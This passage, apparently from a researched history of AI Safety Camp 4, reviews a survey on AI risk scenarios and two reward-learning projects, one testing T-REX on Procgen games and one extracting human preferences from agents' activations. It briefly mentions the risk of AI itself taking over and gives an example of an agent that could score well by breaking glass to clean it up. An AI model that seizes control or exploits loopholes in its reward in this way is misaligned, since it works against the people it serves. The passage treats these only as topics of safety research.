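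The team published only a summary and offered the full results only to people who explained why they wanted them. The summary gives no reason for this, but according to AISC's list of outputs, the team shared the full results with researchers at FHI and elsewhere and held back from wider publication because of "PR-risks". They had also promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers, and took some time to agree with everyone on which statistics to release. A longer paper circulated privately. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discussed it in 2021 and noted that it was not public. Outsiders therefore could not check the analysis, and the published summary does not give a separate median for each scenario.

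The results are best read as a record of one group of specialists' views in August 2020. A survey in February 2026 covered people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question was not limited to AI and did not assume that a catastrophe had happened, so the figure cannot be compared with those from 2020.

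Their priorities are easier to compare with the earlier scenarios. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. In 2020 this risk had no category of its own and would mostly have fallen under misuse. On average, respondents slightly favoured putting fewer resources into the risk of AI itself taking over, mainly because of those who expected advanced AI to arrive later. The change in priorities may partly reflect who attended. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen many guests who shared a particular outlook and had recommended reading that promoted the concern about human takeovers.

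## The teams that tested reward learning, and the teams with no listed output

Two more AISC4 teams ran experiments on reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from human behaviour or judgements instead of writing it by hand. Anton Makiievskyi, Liang Zhou and Max Chiswick tested whether a learned reward function still works in situations that its training did not cover. Mislav Jurić, Taylor Kulp-McDowall, Arun Raja, Riccardo Volpato and Nevan Wichers looked for human preferences inside the neural network of an agent that had learned to do something else. Neither team got the result it had hoped for, and both said so in their write-ups.

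Reward learning is useful for tasks that are hard to score. The draft report *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (2020), by Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, gives the example of a backflip. It is hard to write a rule that awards points for a good backflip, but most people can watch two short clips and pick the better attempt. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used such choices to train a model to predict reward, then trained an agent to maximize the predicted reward. Handwritten rules also tend to have loopholes. An agent that earns points for cleaning up broken glass may score highest by breaking more glass to clean up.

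### Why the first team used games with fresh levels

Many earlier experiments used Atari games, which repeat the same levels in the same order. An agent can get a high score by memorising the levels, and a reward model could similarly memorise which screens go with a high score.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates the levels. Researchers can train a system on one set of levels and test it on another. Memorising the first set doesn't help on the second, so a large drop in performance suggests poor generalisation. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* reports that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels of CoinRun, an early game of this kind, did much better on those levels than on new ones, and that agents still overfitted somewhat with 16,000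 training levels.

The AISC4 team tried the Procgen games and chose four that differed in play and scoring. In CoinRun, the player dodges enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. In BigFish, the player starts as a small fish and grows by eating others. StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter. In FruitBot, the player collects fruit and avoids things like eggs and ice cream. FruitBot is the only one of the four that also takes points away.

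### From demonstrations to a reward function

The team used T-REX, a method that Brown and colleagues had published in 2019. It learns from a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and its inventors had produced agents that outperformed the demonstrations using only 12 of them. The code was public, but it was written for other environments, so the team rebuilt its main parts to work with Procgen. The experiment had four steps:

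1. Train agents on each game's true score with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and save copies of them as they improve.
2. Record 2,000 demonstrations per game, each on a different level and each by a randomly chosen copy, so that the play ranges from clumsy to skilled. Keep 1,500 for training and 500 for testing.
3. Cut the training demonstrations into short snippets and compare them in pairs. Adjust the reward model until it tends to give a higher total to the snippet from the better demonstration.
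4. Train new agents on the model's scores instead of the game's.

The demonstrations were ranked by game score rather than by human judgment, which made the task easier than real reward learning, where people make mistakes. The labels on the snippets were much less reliable than this ranking. A good demonstration can include a bad few seconds, and T-REX still ranks those seconds above a good moment from a poor demonstration.

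Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick tried nine training-set sizes, from 9 demonstrations to 1,000, with five runs at each size. They measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards, and how often the model correctly identified which of two snippets came from the demonstration with the higher total score. They expected models trained on few demonstrations to overfit and models trained on more to do better.

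The models chose the right snippet fairly often, so they had learned something, but the correlations were inconsistent and some were strongly negative. The team trained a few new agents on the learned rewards, and they performed very badly. The draft, dated 17 July 2020, has placeholders for the graphs and gives no figures for accuracy or correlation.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021) explains that an agent may fail because the learned reward is wrong or because training failed to make the most of a good one. The paper's method, EPIC, avoids this problem by comparing two reward functions directly, without training an agent. Adam Gleave, who was developing the method, sent the team his working paper and code before publication. The team spent a few days trying to add EPIC to their experiment but could not get it to work.

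### What the reward models had learned

When the team plotted the predicted reward over the course of each demonstration, they found that the models gave negative scores to early moments and higher scores to later ones. The team called this a "U" shape, presumably because the running total falls before it rises. A model could produce this pattern by scoring moments by how late they occur, with hardly any knowledge of the game.

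That rule can look successful because, in many games, players who survive longer also score more. In CoinRun, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the only reward is for collecting the coin, which ends the level, so all the true reward comes at the end. Makiievskyi and colleagues began to suspect that T-REX had never learned much more than this rule, since they saw little sign in the original paper that its agents had learned anything beyond staying alive. They were unsure how a model could distinguish early from late on a level it had never seen. Their best guess was that it used the backgrounds, because Procgen has a fixed number of them, but they had not yet found a way to remove the backgrounds and check.

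In a test they called cheating, they also gave the model each snippet's true score instead of a label based on the whole demonstration. Results improved a lot on several games, which suggests that the unreliable labels were a large part of the problem.

The reward model still failed on FruitBot, where the predicted reward rose when the agent picked up fruit but didn't fall when it hit something else. One explanation was that trained agents avoid the bad items, so the model's training data contained few examples of agents losing points. The team found this unsatisfying, because they had deliberately included poor demonstrations, and adding more of them made no difference in early tests. They could not rule out a bug in their code.

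The experiment therefore left the original question open. The team had not yet got a reward model to work on familiar levels, so they could not attribute its failure on new levels to the levels being new. They had started a sensible check, running Procgen with a fixed sequence of levels, as in an Atari game, but had no solid results yet. Their largest training set covered only 1,000 levels, well within the range where OpenAI's agents overfitted badly, although a reward model may need fewer levels than an agent.

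By July the team doubted that T-REX was worth pursuing. They thought they might have done better to start with an older method, such as Christiano's, but working code for those methods was harder to find and would take a long time to write. Chiswick later helped organise AISC5, where another team studied a related problem, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. That team's paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, became one of the programme's best-known outputs.

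In 2025, researchers were still working on how to make learned rewards transfer. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) describes an attempt to learn a reward function from two versions of a simulated four-legged robot, each with different legs disabled, and use it on a third. The method relies on features that stay much the same across versions, such as the movement of the torso. Disabling different legs is a narrower change than generating a new game level, but it still required a special method.

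### Looking for preferences inside an agent

The second team started from the idea that an agent acting among people may have to learn what they want, even if its own reward concerns something else. For example, a delivery robot that keeps annoying pedestrians will probably make slow progress. If the agent has learned what people want, that information should be somewhere in its activations, the numbers its network computes as it responds to each situation. Researchers could then train a small model to extract those preferences from the activations and use its output as a reward function. They would hope to need far fewer human judgements than if they started from scratch.

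Wichers, who worked at Google Research, had tested the idea before the camp. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020), submitted that February, he trained classifiers to predict whether a simulated human's preferences were satisfied. He measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier that used the agent's activations had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.8 for one that used the raw state of the environment.

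The AISC4 team wanted to confirm this with other methods of extracting preferences and in other environments. They described the work in *Extraction of human preferences* (2021). Their first environment was the grid-shaped world from Wichers's paper, in which an agent collects apples near a simulated human. If the agent takes too many, the human gets angry and switches on an electric fence, which reduces the agent's reward. The preference to extract was the number of apples the human would tolerate.

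The second environment used the shooting game Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire, and the scene also included an infected marine and a monster that represented the human. The word "preference" had a very different meaning here from its usual one, and referred to whether the monster was attacking the agent or the marine.

The team compared a baseline that learned only from observations of the environment with three methods that also used the trained agent. Each predictor learned from just 50 labelled examples. The scores are AUCs averaged over ten runs.

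| Method | Grid world | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Add new layers to part of the agent's network and train them | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Train a separate network on observations (baseline) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Simplify the activations, then train a predictor on them | 0.82 | not listed |
| Search the agent's network for a smaller network that predicts the preference | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The comparison with the baseline matters more than the scores. An agent's activations depend on what it observes, so they usually contain some information about the human even if the agent has learned nothing useful. The idea helps only if the preference is easier to read from the activations than from the observations.

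In the grid world, the best method beat the baseline by 0.02. The team did not report how much the runs varied, so the difference could easily be chance. In Doom there was no advantage, even after 60 rounds of tuning. The team concluded that they had not significantly improved on the earlier paper and stopped.

The grid-world result also makes the earlier paper look a little weaker. Wichers had found a gap of 0.13 between activations and raw state. Most of that gap disappeared because the raw-state baseline rose from 0.8 to 0.89, while the best score from the agent's network barely changed. Part of the original advantage may have come from a weak baseline, although differences in the classifiers or the amount of data could also explain the smaller gap.

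One commenter suggested that the method could help only with preferences of medium difficulty. If a preference is too easy, a predictor can learn it from observations alone, and if it is too hard, the agent won't have learned it either. Jurić agreed, thought the grid world was probably too easy, and admitted that the team had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition. He and Raja had also been preparing an environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II, but training took a lot of compute and was unstable, and they dropped it after the poor results in Doom. The findings are decent evidence against the method in the two small environments tested, but weak evidence against the general idea.

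The idea has since done better with language models. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about what people like and dislike, so they have far more opportunity to pick up preferences than an agent playing Doom. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) reports that a single direction in some models' numerical representations of text is a reasonable measure of how good a situation is for people. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), by Chai, Mitra and colleagues, uses a few labelled examples to steer a language model's activations so that it can act as a reward model without further training.

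### Advice from established researchers

The preference team thanked Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Jacob Hilton and Christos Dimitrakakis for research advice during the camp. Christiano had led the 2017 work that the project built on, and Hilton had helped develop both Procgen and the technique the team used to simplify activations. Gleave also helped the other team, so at least two of the six AISC4 teams were in touch with researchers who knew their exact subject. Habryka had seen no sign of such contact when he reviewed the second camp's work in 2019.

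The organisers may not deserve all the credit, because Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick got some of their help by emailing researchers who had written papers. They had been hesitant to send these emails and were surprised by how thorough the replies were.

### When the preference team did its work

AISC's list of outputs puts the preference team's post under AISC4 and its code under AISC5, with the same five names for both. The post appeared on 24 August 2021, almost three months after AISC5 ended and more than fifteen months after AISC4. The team thanked its advisers for help during the 2020 camp, so the project clearly began at AISC4. It probably continued into the period of AISC5, but the list is not firm evidence of that.

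The list does not seem to follow a consistent rule for assigning outputs to camps. It includes one project on agents with several objectives under AISC5, AISC6 and AISC7, as if each output belonged to the camp nearest its completion. By that rule, the preference team's post should not be under AISC4. Kulp-McDowall appears in both of the team's entries but did not sign the post, so he may have left before the end.

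### The two teams without listed outputs

AISC's statistics show six teams at AISC4, but the list has outputs from only four. Neither document names the other two teams, their members or their topics.

The count of six could be wrong, because AISC's team numbers are not always reliable. The statistics list twelve teams for AISC5's 22 participants, while the organisers' own round-up, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, puts the number at six. The AISC4 figures are consistent, however. The list names 15 people across the four known teams. If all of them were among the 24 participants, the remaining nine would be enough for two teams of four or five.

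The two teams with no listed output may well have produced something. The list relies on people to add their work, and it has gaps for other camps too. It includes eight of the ten teams from the second camp, although Habryka reported that every team there had produced a write-up or some code, and only four of the nine Madrid teams. By that standard, AISC4's four out of six is fairly good. Disappointing results don't obviously explain the gap either, since both reward-learning teams are on the list.

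The two teams do not appear in AISC's record of later funding. When it raised money for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reported that projects started at its camps had later received $1.4 million in grants. The only AISC4 project it included was the survey of expert views, which received $5,000 from the LTFF.
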